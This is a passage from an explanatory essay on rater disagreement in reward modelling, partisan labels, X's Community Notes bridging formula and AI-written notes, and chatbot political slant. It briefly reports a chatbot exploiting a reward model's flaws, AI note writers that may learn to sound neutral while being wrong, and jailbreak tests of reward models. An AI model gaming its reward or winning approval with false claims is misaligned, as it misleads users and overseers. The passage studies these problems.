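One remedy is to ask raters how confident they are and give confident labels more weight. Suppose the 60 raters who choose A rate their confidence at 3 out of 5, and the 40 who choose B rate theirs at 5. The weighted totals are 180 for A and 200 for B, so the preference flips, and the reward model learns to score B about 0.11 higher than A.

This weighting would make sense if confident raters were more likely to be right, which a developer can test on questions with known answers. But the football referees who judged clips alone were more confident than the players and agreed with one another no more than the players did. On a contested question, a rating of 5 may only mean that someone feels strongly or belongs to a side that does. Raters who learn about the weighting can also claim a 5 however confident they are. If all 100 do so, the totals are 300 and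 200, the same ratio as an unweighted count.

A better argument for giving a minority extra weight is that it may have more at stake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose the information takes one point of benefit from each of 80 students and gives ten points to each of the other 20. Including it does more good than harm (200 points against 80), but training on the students' choices would lead the chatbot to leave it out. Confidence ratings wouldn't fix this, because a well-off student can be certain that the information is useless to them.

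Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the student's income and a rater's political party or interpretation of the instructions. They prove that Bradley–Terry training with hidden context ranks answers by how often each one beats the others on average. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule under which voters can gain by misreporting their preferences.

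Suppose 51 raters prefer answer A to B, 49 prefer B to A, and all 100 think a third answer, C, is the worst. If they compare every pair honestly, A wins an average of 75.5% of its comparisons and B wins 74.5%. If the 49 falsely say that C is better than A, A's average drops to 51%, below B's. A partisan minority can therefore make its preferred answer win by ranking the majority's favorite below an answer it considers worse, even when there are no confidence ratings to exaggerate.

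### Why raters prefer different answers

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) examined why raters disagreed in two public datasets built mainly from real users' requests. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 5. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone's preference was slight. The earlier public version of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement.

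The researchers read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request was unclear | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
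| Refusals | Limits of the chatbot's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refused, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or garbled text | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair could have several causes. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and neither length is wrong.

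Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes by raters. The table supports the claim about taste better than the claim about mistakes. The researchers inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the raters, and none of the ten categories is for a rater's own mistake. The "errors" are in the chatbots' answers, and some raters may have overlooked them. If a rater disagreed with the others because they had skipped most of the 356 words, the researchers would probably have attributed the disagreement to length.

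The researchers then trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. One model, which predicted HelpSteer2 scores, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters had agreed on a winner. When raters had strong preferences in opposite directions, the average gap was 1.34 points, well above the 0.86 for pairs that most raters had called a tie. The size of the gap was evidently somewhat useful for identifying equally good answers, but of little use for identifying pairs that would divide people.

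Zhang and colleagues' own models predict a range of scores for each answer. One predicts a mean and a spread, and learns from all the raters' labels, including ties and whether a preference was slight or strong. Another predicts what share of raters would give each score from 1 to 5, and treats an answer as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. The last two columns below show the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divisive than one on which raters agreed, so 0.50 is guessing:

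| Reward model | Chose the rater's preferred answer: MultiPref | Same: HelpSteer2 | Detected divided pairs: MultiPref | Same: HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66% | 68% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 65% | 68% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread, Siththaranjan and colleagues' method | 53% | 57% | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mean and spread, Zhang and colleagues' method | 66% | 68% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
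| Shares of each score | – | 66% | – | 0.65 |

The ordinary models did slightly worse than guessing at finding pairs that people disagreed about. The new models did better, with little or no loss of accuracy, but even the best score, 0.65, is too low for a model to replace asking several people.

AI judges, the language models that developers use to compare answers in place of people, had the same weakness. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when raters had disagreed (74% of pairs) as when they had agreed (73%). This matters most when one answer refuses a request and the other complies. When people disagreed about such pairs, the judge preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Judging this way lowers the scores of models whose developers want them to refuse whenever some users would want a refusal.

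Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive requests from general tests of ability. They used their model to find the 50 most divisive requests in WildBench, a test that relies on an AI judge. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and the judge favored the complying answer in all 21. Removing these requests makes the test fairer, but the developer then needs another way to check refusals.

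### Dropping disputed pairs or recording the vote

Developers can also drop disputed pairs from the training data, which assumes that those pairs contain little useful information. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students labeled 720 pairs, with two students on each. Removing the 13% of pairs on which the two students differed most raised kappa from 0.43 to 0.72. As with VariErr, the rise in agreement is weak evidence that the remaining labels are more accurate.

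The same students also scored each answer separately. Overall agreement was similar, with a kappa of 0.48, but the sets of highly disputed items from the two formats overlapped by only about 25%. Some of the mismatch must be due to chance, since a single careless label can create a dispute between two people. But whether a pair counts as disputed also seems to depend heavily on the format, so a developer who deletes disputed pairs may be removing some that are disputed only because of how the question was asked.

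A *soft label* keeps the pair and records the vote, so a 60–40 split for A enters the training data as 0.6 instead of a win. This assumes there are enough raters and they are a fair sample of the people whose preferences matter. With four raters, a pair that divides the population evenly still gets a unanimous vote one time in eight.

Soft labels stop the reward model from learning an exaggerated lead. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) used reward models to train a chatbot. With the reward model based on majority labels, the chatbot's answers quickly got worse because it learned to exploit that model's flaws. They don't report the same rapid decline for the soft-label version. But as they point out, a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by narrowing the gap between scores. The two cases behind the 0.41 therefore remain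 indistinguishable.

### A score with a spread

A reward model that predicts both a mean μ and a spread σ for each answer has somewhere to put disagreement:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which serves the same purpose here as the logistic function. A large σ is supposed to mean that people's opinions of the answer vary widely.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They removed the record of which question each rater had answered, which made it hidden context. Then they tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one:

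| Reward model | Labels used | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the bottom 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method in the last row uses a score near the bottom of each answer's predicted range, so a very helpful but harmful answer does badly. This worked even though nobody told the model that the raters had answered different questions.

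Judging answers cautiously, by the low end of their ratings, can backfire in politics because it lets any sizeable group block an answer, whatever its reasons. Suppose 60 raters score an accurate answer about an election at 9 out of 10, and 40 score it at 2 because it embarrasses their party. A vague answer that everyone scores at 4 would rank higher.

The spread is also hard to measure. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and every spread by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so choices between pairs cannot determine the size of either. They solve this by collecting two more labels for each answer, which record whether it passes a low and a high threshold of quality. With thresholds at 0 and 2, an answer that passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 16% of the time has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the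 mean is still 1 but the spread is 2.

When trained on MultiPref, one version of this method scored 80.4% on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 71.7% for a soft-label Bradley–Terry model. On the PPE-P benchmark, it scored slightly lower than the Bradley–Terry model, 58.2% to 59.3%. The threshold labels came from AI models rather than from a group of people. A single AI score for an answer contains no information about disagreement, and some of the gain on RewardBench may have come from the AI's quality scores, which the Bradley–Terry model did not receive.

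Even an accurate mean and spread may not show that raters split into two groups. If 60 people score an answer at 9 and 40 score it at 2, the mean is 6.2 and the spread about 3.4. A normal curve with those values peaks near 6, a score that nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human ratings often form clusters or opposed groups. Its model can predict several peaks, and does so more often for answers that raters disagreed about more.

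### Separate scores for separate raters

A developer can train a separate reward model for each group or rater instead of predicting one range for everybody. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes jury learning, in which the system models every rater in the dataset and the developer then decides which people or groups should determine the result, and in what proportions.

Models for groups assume that members share stable preferences. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that small groups may provide too little data. Models for individuals need even more data per person. They can also create echo chambers if each user gets a chatbot trained on the preferences of similar people.

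Halpern and colleagues train a small set of reward models without using the raters' identities. For each pair of responses, A and B, they aim for the share of models that score A higher to match the share of people who prefer A. On four datasets, two to four models together matched the votes better than any single model that always scores the majority's choice higher. This is a weak comparison, since a single model that always scores one response higher cannot represent a 60–40 vote.

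Ignoring raters' identities also makes partisanship undetectable. Suppose raters split evenly over an answer about taxes and over another about immigration. No one can tell from the totals whether the same half took one party's side both times or the two choices were unrelated. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of raters would fit the same votes, and do not try to recover the real one.

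They also show how to discard extreme models, which disagree with people far more often than the best single model would. If 40% of raters oppose the other 60% on everything, a model of the smaller group disagrees with a random rater 60% of the time and a model of the larger group 40% of the time, so both would be kept. If the smaller group is only 10% of raters, the figures are 90% and 10%, and its model would probably be discarded. This protects users from fringe views, but it could also exclude the views of a small group of experts.

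### A score for each reading of the rule

If raters disagree because they read an instruction differently, a developer can record each rater's reading *z* and give it to the reward model along with the answer:

P(a rater with reading z prefers A to B) = logistic(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Suppose 60 raters take "helpful" to mean brief and 40 take it to mean thorough. Answer A is shorter than answer B, and 57 of the first group and 3 of the second choose it. The overall vote is again 60 to 40. The reward model now learns a separate gap for each reading, 2.94 in A's favour for the first and 2.51 in B's favour for the second. These two gaps describe both groups far better than a single gap of 0.41 does.

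Models trained separately on helpfulness labels and harmlessness labels were each much better at their own task than a model trained on both. With separate models, the developer still has to choose whether the chatbot will prioritize helpfulness or harmlessness, or how to balance them, but makes that choice openly instead of leaving it to the proportions of each label in the dataset.

The method assumes that raters can state their reading and that the reading explains their choice. But a partisan rater can adopt whichever reading supports the answer they prefer. To reduce that risk, the developer can ask for the reading before showing the answers, or infer it from the rater's other labels.

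Telling a chatbot to take a particular perspective takes fewer resources, but Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models asked to do this often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers. "Prefer the shorter answer" is a much narrower instruction than "answer like a conservative", so it may cause fewer of these problems.

### When a mistake looks like a point of view

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about a medicine. A is clearer, but its last line gives the wrong dose. Sixty raters miss the mistake and choose A, while 40 notice it and choose B. Each method would handle the votes differently:

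| Method | What becomes of the wrong dose |
|---|---|
| Majority label | A counts as the better answer |
| Dropping disputed pairs | The pair disappears, along with the 40 correct labels |
| Soft label | A keeps a lead of 0.41 |
| Mean and spread | A looks like an answer that divides opinion |
| A model for each rater | Sixty people appear not to mind wrong doses |
| A score for each reading | People with the same reading still disagree, which is a reason to check |

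Soft labels, spreads and per-rater models all represent the factual error as a difference in perspective. Judging answers by the bottom of their range might still keep A from users, but only because 40 people happened to notice the dose. It might not if only two had noticed. Recording raters' interpretations is safer, although it would fail if everyone who wanted a brief answer had also skipped the last line.

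*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to separate errors from disagreement by filtering out logically inconsistent labels. Its model then learns from disagreement that is milder than a split vote. In the paper's example, two raters prefer the first answer and call it good, but one calls the second answer normal and the other calls it bad. A consistency check would not catch the 60 raters, because someone who has overlooked a wrong dose can still give consistent labels.

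A difference in perspective can also be mistaken for an error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats unreliable preference labels as noise that a reward model should not memorise, and estimates that noise affects nearly 50% of the labels in some datasets. Some of this "noise" probably comes from people who wanted a different answer, because if half of all choices between two answers were mistakes, the data would be no better than coin tosses.

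None of these methods can identify factual disputes from the votes alone. The developer has to check the facts first, perhaps by showing all 100 raters the last line and asking them to choose again. The choice of reward model then concerns only the disagreement that remains.

### What a rater is for

How a developer should treat the remaining disagreement depends on why it asked people for their judgments. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training a chatbot on a reward model's scores.

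In the *extension* model, raters stand in for the developer's staff, who can't judge every answer. Coyne's example is OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to "our preferences", and they tended to reject applicants for the rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

In the *evidence* model, raters help the developer learn either a fact, such as whether a dose is right, or what the public thinks, such as whether people find a joke offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early work in this category because the company let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not select them for agreement.

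In the *authority* model, raters help decide how the chatbot should behave, and their choices count because of whom they represent. A lone crowdworker has no such authority, but Coyne thinks a random or representative group could have it, provided the developer has agreed to be bound by the result.

The Democratic and Republican raters disagreed over whether a chatbot had misrepresented a senator's voting record. Under the extension model, the developer would compare their labels with its own policy and overrule any that departed from it. Partisanship in a label would matter only as a sign that the rater was unlikely to follow the policy.

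Partisanship makes labels much weaker evidence about a fact. A majority of 101 independent raters who are each right 60% of the time will be right about 98% of the time. If they all repeat their party's line, and the line is right 60% of the time, the majority is right no more often than a single rater. The developer should look up the senator's votes instead. But if the labels are evidence about public opinion, the developer should keep the partisan split, because it is part of that opinion, and weight each party by its share of the population.

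Under the authority model, a partisan label is a vote, and voters don't have to be impartial. Coyne suggests majority rule as the starting point, partly because people who lose on one issue can expect to win on others. That argument fails when the same party loses every time, as happens with partisan labels. One alternative is bridging, which counts support from people who usually disagree with each other.

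Coyne recommends choosing a role for each kind of question, and would use the authority model for political controversies. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Coyne accepts that the election has a factual winner, but thinks the public should have a say in whether the chatbot refuses. This is defensible only if the developer uses a representative group's vote to decide whether the chatbot discusses the election, and not as evidence about who won.

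Mixing the roles can hide partisanship. Suppose a developer says that its raters represent the public, but removes those who often disagree with its staff. If the staff lean towards one party, the developer will remove most of the other party's raters. The remaining raters will agree more often and their labels will no longer split by party, although the labels may be more partisan than before. Coyne uses the term *misattribution* for a mismatch between what a developer says about its raters and how it uses them, and warns that this can make the developer seem less responsible for the chatbot than it is.

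### Disagreement as an end in itself

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further than Coyne in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (German for "end in itself"). They argue that researchers first treated disagreement between raters as noise, then as a signal that could improve a model, and should now preserve it for its own sake because it reflects the variety of human values. They want developers to recruit raters who reflect the people a system will serve, publish each rater's labels, and collect scores and written comments as well as choices between two responses.

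Coyne would preserve disagreement among raters for some purposes, but sees no reason to keep it when they are only extending a developer's judgement about tone. Xu and colleagues think that discarding such disagreement loses something valuable, even if keeping it would not improve the chatbot.

Their argument covers only *legitimate* disagreement, and they acknowledge in an appendix that nobody can yet reliably distinguish it from error. They cite Zhang and colleagues as showing that annotation errors account for less than 25% of disagreement in preference data, but that figure is for errors made by the chatbots, not by the raters.

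Partisanship makes the difficulty worse, because an honest label and a dishonest one can be identical. A Republican and a Democrat may sincerely disagree about how much context a fair answer needs, which is the kind of difference Xu and colleagues want to protect. Another rater may know the answer is fair but mark it down to help a party. Preserving every label would protect both kinds and reward the dishonest rater for exaggerating. Publishing individual labels does at least let others look for raters who always favour one side.

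When a system needs a single decision, Xu and colleagues suggest copying courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it. This would suit partisan disputes better than a soft label, because the reasons in a dissent can show whether raters disagree about the facts or about the rule.

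## Community Notes and ratings from opposed camps

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the largest working system designed for partisan raters. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if it gets enough support from people who usually disagree with each other, an approach called *bridging*. The programme began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. X publishes the code, notes and ratings, so outsiders can check how the system works.

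### How the formula removes loyalty

The algorithm tries to predict every rating, counting "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, gave the formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, iᵤ the rater's leniency, iₙ the note's helpfulness, fᵤ the rater's viewpoint and fₙ the note's viewpoint. The product of the two viewpoints raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

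The software infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings, without asking for their party. It finds the numbers that best reproduce the ratings, so people who keep approving the same notes get similar viewpoint scores. The scale reflects whatever divides the raters most, which need not be political left and right.

The product of the viewpoints is the part of a rating that depends on the rater's side. The algorithm ignores this product and uses only iₙ to decide whether to show a note. In the 2022 version, a note needed an iₙ of at least 0.40 to be shown. A score of −0.08 or less made it "not helpful", and anything in between meant "needs more ratings". The software also penalised large values of μ, iᵤ and iₙ five times as heavily as large viewpoints, so it attributed ratings to viewpoint where possible.

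Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the same core formula, although X has added other checks around it. The 2022 version already had one such check, which dropped raters after a first round of scoring if their early ratings had matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time. This and a similar test for note writers removed about half of the raters. Such filters exclude careless raters, but can also exclude those who are often in a minority and right.

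### Two notes with the same share of votes

Suppose ten people rate each of two notes, and eight of the ten call each note helpful. Members of one camp have a viewpoint of +1 and members of the other −1. Everyone is equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.2.

| | First camp: helpful votes | Second camp: helpful votes | Overall | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
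| Note B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.6 |

For note A, the formula has to produce 1 for the first camp and 0 for the second, which it can do with 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. Note B needs no viewpoint term, because 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for both camps. The 2022 penalties reduce the helpfulness score from 0.3 to about 0.25 for note A and from 0.6 to about 0.52 for note B, so only note B passes the 0.40 threshold.

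In effect, the formula averages each camp's ratings separately and then gives the two averages roughly equal weight, however many people from each camp rate the note. So another hundred supporters from the first camp would not get note A shown. But neither camp has an absolute veto. With these numbers and equal turnout, a note that one camp supports unanimously needs support from about a third of the other camp to be shown.

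A crowd from one camp can still hide a note that was already showing. If eight more members of the second camp rate note B unhelpful, its support in that camp falls from 80% to 31%, and its helpfulness drops from 0.52 to about 0.30. Something like this may have happened to a note refuting a claim that an account called Shadow of Ezra made about Jacqueline Kennedy. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the note reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it down, and the note lost its status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change, but researchers found at least twenty other such appeals from that channel and a second one.

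### What the notes achieve

Tech Policy Press described a 2022 study of early Birdwatch data by Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand. People chose which posts and notes to judge, and they were more likely to write critical notes about tweets from the opposing camp and to rate notes by that camp's supporters as unhelpful.

Their criticism could still be right. MIT Sloan reports that professional fact-checkers examined 57 tweets that Birdwatch users had flagged as misleading, and in 86% of cases at least one fact-checker agreed. Requiring only one to agree is a lenient standard, but the result suggests that people can choose which tweets to flag for partisan reasons and still flag misleading ones. Martel thought partisanship gave people a good incentive to check facts.

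Evidence on the accuracy of the notes is encouraging but narrow. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which found that 97% were entirely accurate. The figure may be lower for breaking news, because there is less published research to cite than there is on vaccines.

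Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter tested whether notes change what people believe. In a survey of 15,935 users in April 2022, people who saw a misleading tweet with a highly scored note were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim than people who saw the tweet alone. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier survey, notes chosen by bridging reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a simple supermajority of 84%. However, the team had used that survey to choose between algorithms, and choosing the best performer this way usually overstates its effect. The later survey didn't repeat the comparison.

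Bridging raised Republicans' helpfulness ratings of the notes by about 10 percentage points and Democrats' by about 3. Even so, in the later survey, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans called the algorithm's selected notes helpful.

The notes made people less likely to agree with a tweet's claim but not significantly less likely to call the tweet "accurate". Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people reject the specific claim but think the tweet expresses a larger truth. People evidently interpret "Is this accurate?" in different ways, even though it sounds like a factual question, so an evaluator would learn more by asking about the particular claim.

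Notes also reduce sharing. In a Twitter experiment, people randomly chosen to see notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the tweets. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, studied whole posts instead of individual decisions. They tracked 40,074 posts from 2023 and compared each post that received a note with a weighted mix of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, matching the two on their history before the note. Once a note appeared, reposts over the next 48 hours were 45.7% lower than expected, but total reposts since the post went up were only 11.4% lower.

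About three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the notes appeared, since halting 45.7% of the remaining reposts prevented only 11.4% of the total. Part of the delay is deliberate. According to a March 2025 change to X's documentation, every note waits at least 30 minutes to gather more ratings, and up to 180 if a model predicts that it will lose its helpful status. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) says that criticism of the delays led X to announce a trial of a new scoring method in November 2025. In July 2026, Musk said that X would message users about posts that later received a note, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*. The messages could reach some of the people who saw a post before its note appeared, but they can't undo those people's reposts.

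### When one camp is wrong about a fact

Most proposed notes never appear. In the 2023 data, only 16.9% of posts with a proposed note received a visible one. Poynter (2024) reported that fewer than 6% of roughly 15,000 notes reached helpful status in the three days before the 2024 US election. Before the 2026 midterms, the company NewsGuard examined false election claims and found that Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

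Requiring support from both camps will hide some correct notes. Suppose a post claims that voting machines switched thousands of votes, and a note links to a hand recount that found nothing wrong. Everyone in one camp and 10% of the other rate the note helpful. If each camp has the same number of raters and the other numbers are the same as before, the note's helpfulness score is about 0.30, so it stays hidden. A false note with the same ratings would get the same score, because the formula uses only information about who rated the note helpful.

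*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) gives a reason to think such cases are common. DiResta, who supports the idea of Community Notes, says that belief in rigged elections has become doctrine in Donald Trump's political movement. If so, the notes that voters most need before an election may be the least likely to win support from both sides.

But the low percentages don't show how often this happens. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, report that 54% of undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, which is effectively the minimum for a note to appear. Those notes had too few raters, whether or not the two camps agreed about them. Some hidden notes are also wrong or unnecessary. Poynter estimated that only about 13% of the notes in those three days before the 2024 election were about the election, so the 6% can't mainly reflect partisan deadlock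 over it. And NewsGuard's figure combines false posts for which a note failed with false posts for which nobody wrote one.

Researchers could answer the question with X's public data by asking fact-checkers to identify correct notes, keeping those with similar numbers of ratings, and comparing how often these notes appear when a claim favours one party and when it favours neither. Raters can also tag their reasons, such as "incorrect information" or "argumentative or biased language". If most opponents of a correct note chose the first tag, they were disputing its facts, but if most chose the second, more neutral wording might help the note appear.

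The main argument for a high bar is that showing bad notes would make people lose trust in the system. Wojcik and colleagues accepted more missed notes to show fewer poor ones, because poor notes put the community and Twitter's reputation at risk. They cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favour one side. A system that regularly overruled Republicans might get the same reputation, and then its correct notes would persuade fewer of the people who most needed them.

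The evidence for this is indirect. Bridging made notes more acceptable to Republicans, and Miller and colleagues cite research by Drolsbach and colleagues in which Community Notes increased trust in fact-checks more than generic warning labels did. Neither result shows how much trust people lose when they see a wrong note or a false post left uncorrected. An experiment could vary the number of wrong notes in a mostly correct series and test whether people believe the next correct one.

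Requiring agreement between opposed camps is easier to defend for a platform than for a developer who wants to use the ratings as labels. A platform can leave a doubtful note hidden without calling it false. A developer who trains a model to treat every hidden note as bad would teach it to reject accurate notes that one camp disputes. Training on the ratings could also teach the model falsehoods that both camps believe.

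### Notes written by AI

TikTok and YouTube have tried similar systems, and Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace third-party fact-checking in the United States with notes. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, its system also looks for agreement among people who normally disagree, and a contributor's ratings count only after the first ten. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has proposed factors for Meta to consider before expanding the system to other countries, including safeguards where governments are repressive.

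The biggest change on X is that AI systems now write many of the notes. Since September 2025, anyone who passes X's quality checks has been able to run one that proposes notes, but only people rate them. A year later, the daily number of notes shown had grown by 86%. X's own AI, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed in June 2026. Its notes received only 22% of all ratings, which suggests that it saves raters' time. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had no note proposed by a human.

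X's incentives for AI writers could make the central weakness worse. An AI writer's *hit rate* is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its notes with enough ratings to count. An AI with a 10% hit rate may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. The Community Writer therefore uses a model to predict which posts will get a helpful note and skips many of the rest. Another model tracks each note's ratings, grouped by viewpoint, and can delete the note after as few as three ratings if it seems unlikely to succeed.

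These models are likely to learn to avoid or delete correct notes about partisan falsehoods. Miller and colleagues don't report how many of the abandoned notes were accurate. Fact-checking a sample would show whether the system is saving raters' time or discarding accurate notes on disputed facts.

### Training a model on bridging scores

In 2025, Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, proposed using bridging as a training signal, a method they call *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. A reward model predicts how people with different viewpoints would rate a draft note. The system combines these predictions to estimate the note's helpfulness term, iₙ, and rewards the AI writer for raising it.

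A reward model trained on the overall share of votes would score notes A and B equally. The proposed method would score note B about twice as high as note A. The method needs more data than the usual Bradley–Terry comparison, because the developer must know which ratings came from the same person. Community Notes records this with contributor IDs, but many preference datasets don't.

Li and colleagues foresee two main problems. An AI could learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong, because raters reward what seems helpful. It could also settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest exposing errors by giving raters AI assistants that argue for and against a note, and preventing blandness by rewarding unusual approaches as well as high scores.

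X has put at least part of the idea into practice. The Community Writer includes one version of the Grok language model further trained on what people found helpful in earlier notes, and another that predicts whether a draft will succeed. Miller and colleagues describe this training only in general terms, so it isn't clear whether the reward was an estimated iₙ. They found that, among notes with a settled outcome or enough ratings, the system's notes won helpful status more often than those of other AI writers. Because they tested the system as a whole, this doesn't show how much the extra training contributed.

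It also doesn't show that the notes are more accurate, because the measured outcome was raters' approval. The Community Writer has some protection against invented evidence, including a filter that compares posts containing images or video with screenshots of the note's sources. But a model trained to win approval from both camps needs a separate test of whether its claims are true, preferably one that affects its reward.

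### Asking both parties about a chatbot's slant

Ratings from both camps can also help evaluate a chatbot, even without a formula to combine them. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and collected 180,126 assessments. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), people, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning significantly left. One widely used model seemed to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics.

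The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. Overall, respondents saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The rankings cover models from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

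The result is much more convincing because Democrats and Republicans agreed. If only Republicans had seen a slant, the cause could have been either the answers or the raters, but Democrats had no obvious partisan reason to say that an answer favoured their own side.

But an answer can seem slanted and still be accurate. If a chatbot correctly says that a recount found no fraud, Democrats and Republicans could both call the answer left-leaning because it helps the Democrats. This is less of a problem for the study than it would be for a test about disputed facts, because the researchers mostly chose topics that involve trade-offs between values. Ratings of slant also depend on what people regard as the centre. An answer that Americans in 2025 call left-wing might seem moderate to people in another country.

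The researchers also found that instructing the models to be neutral made their answers more ambivalent and made people see them as less slanted. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. More ambivalence may improve an answer about how much to tax the rich, but it could replace a correct answer about who won an election with a vague one.

A developer who trains a chatbot to reduce slant could therefore make it less informative. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) guards against this by scoring helpfulness as well as balance, with 500 training prompts for each. On the balance prompts, an AI judge rates bias from 1 to 5. An answer earns 4 points for a rating of 3, which counts as balanced, but only 1 point for a rating of 1 or 5. It also earns up to 3 points for being helpful. The AI judge's ratings replace ratings from the two camps, so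 a developer using this method should check a sample of them with Democrats and Republicans. These reviewers could also identify the sentence that made an answer seem slanted, and the developer could check whether it is true before training the chatbot to leave it out.

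## People and models grading against written rules

AI developers now write long documents that set out how their chatbots should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. People and AI models then grade answers against these written rules. Two *graders* can read the same rule differently, much as two referees can when applying Law 12, football's law on fouls.

### How a grade reaches the chatbot

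*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages of Constitutional AI, an early Anthropic method. In the first stage, a chatbot answers a harmful request, and a copy of the model criticises the answer using a principle drawn at random from the constitution. The chatbot rewrites its answer, the process repeats with new principles, and the rewritten answers become training examples. In the second stage, the chatbot writes pairs of answers, and an AI grader picks the one that better follows a randomly drawn principle. Reinforcement learning then uses these choices to train the chatbot, as it would use human preference labels.

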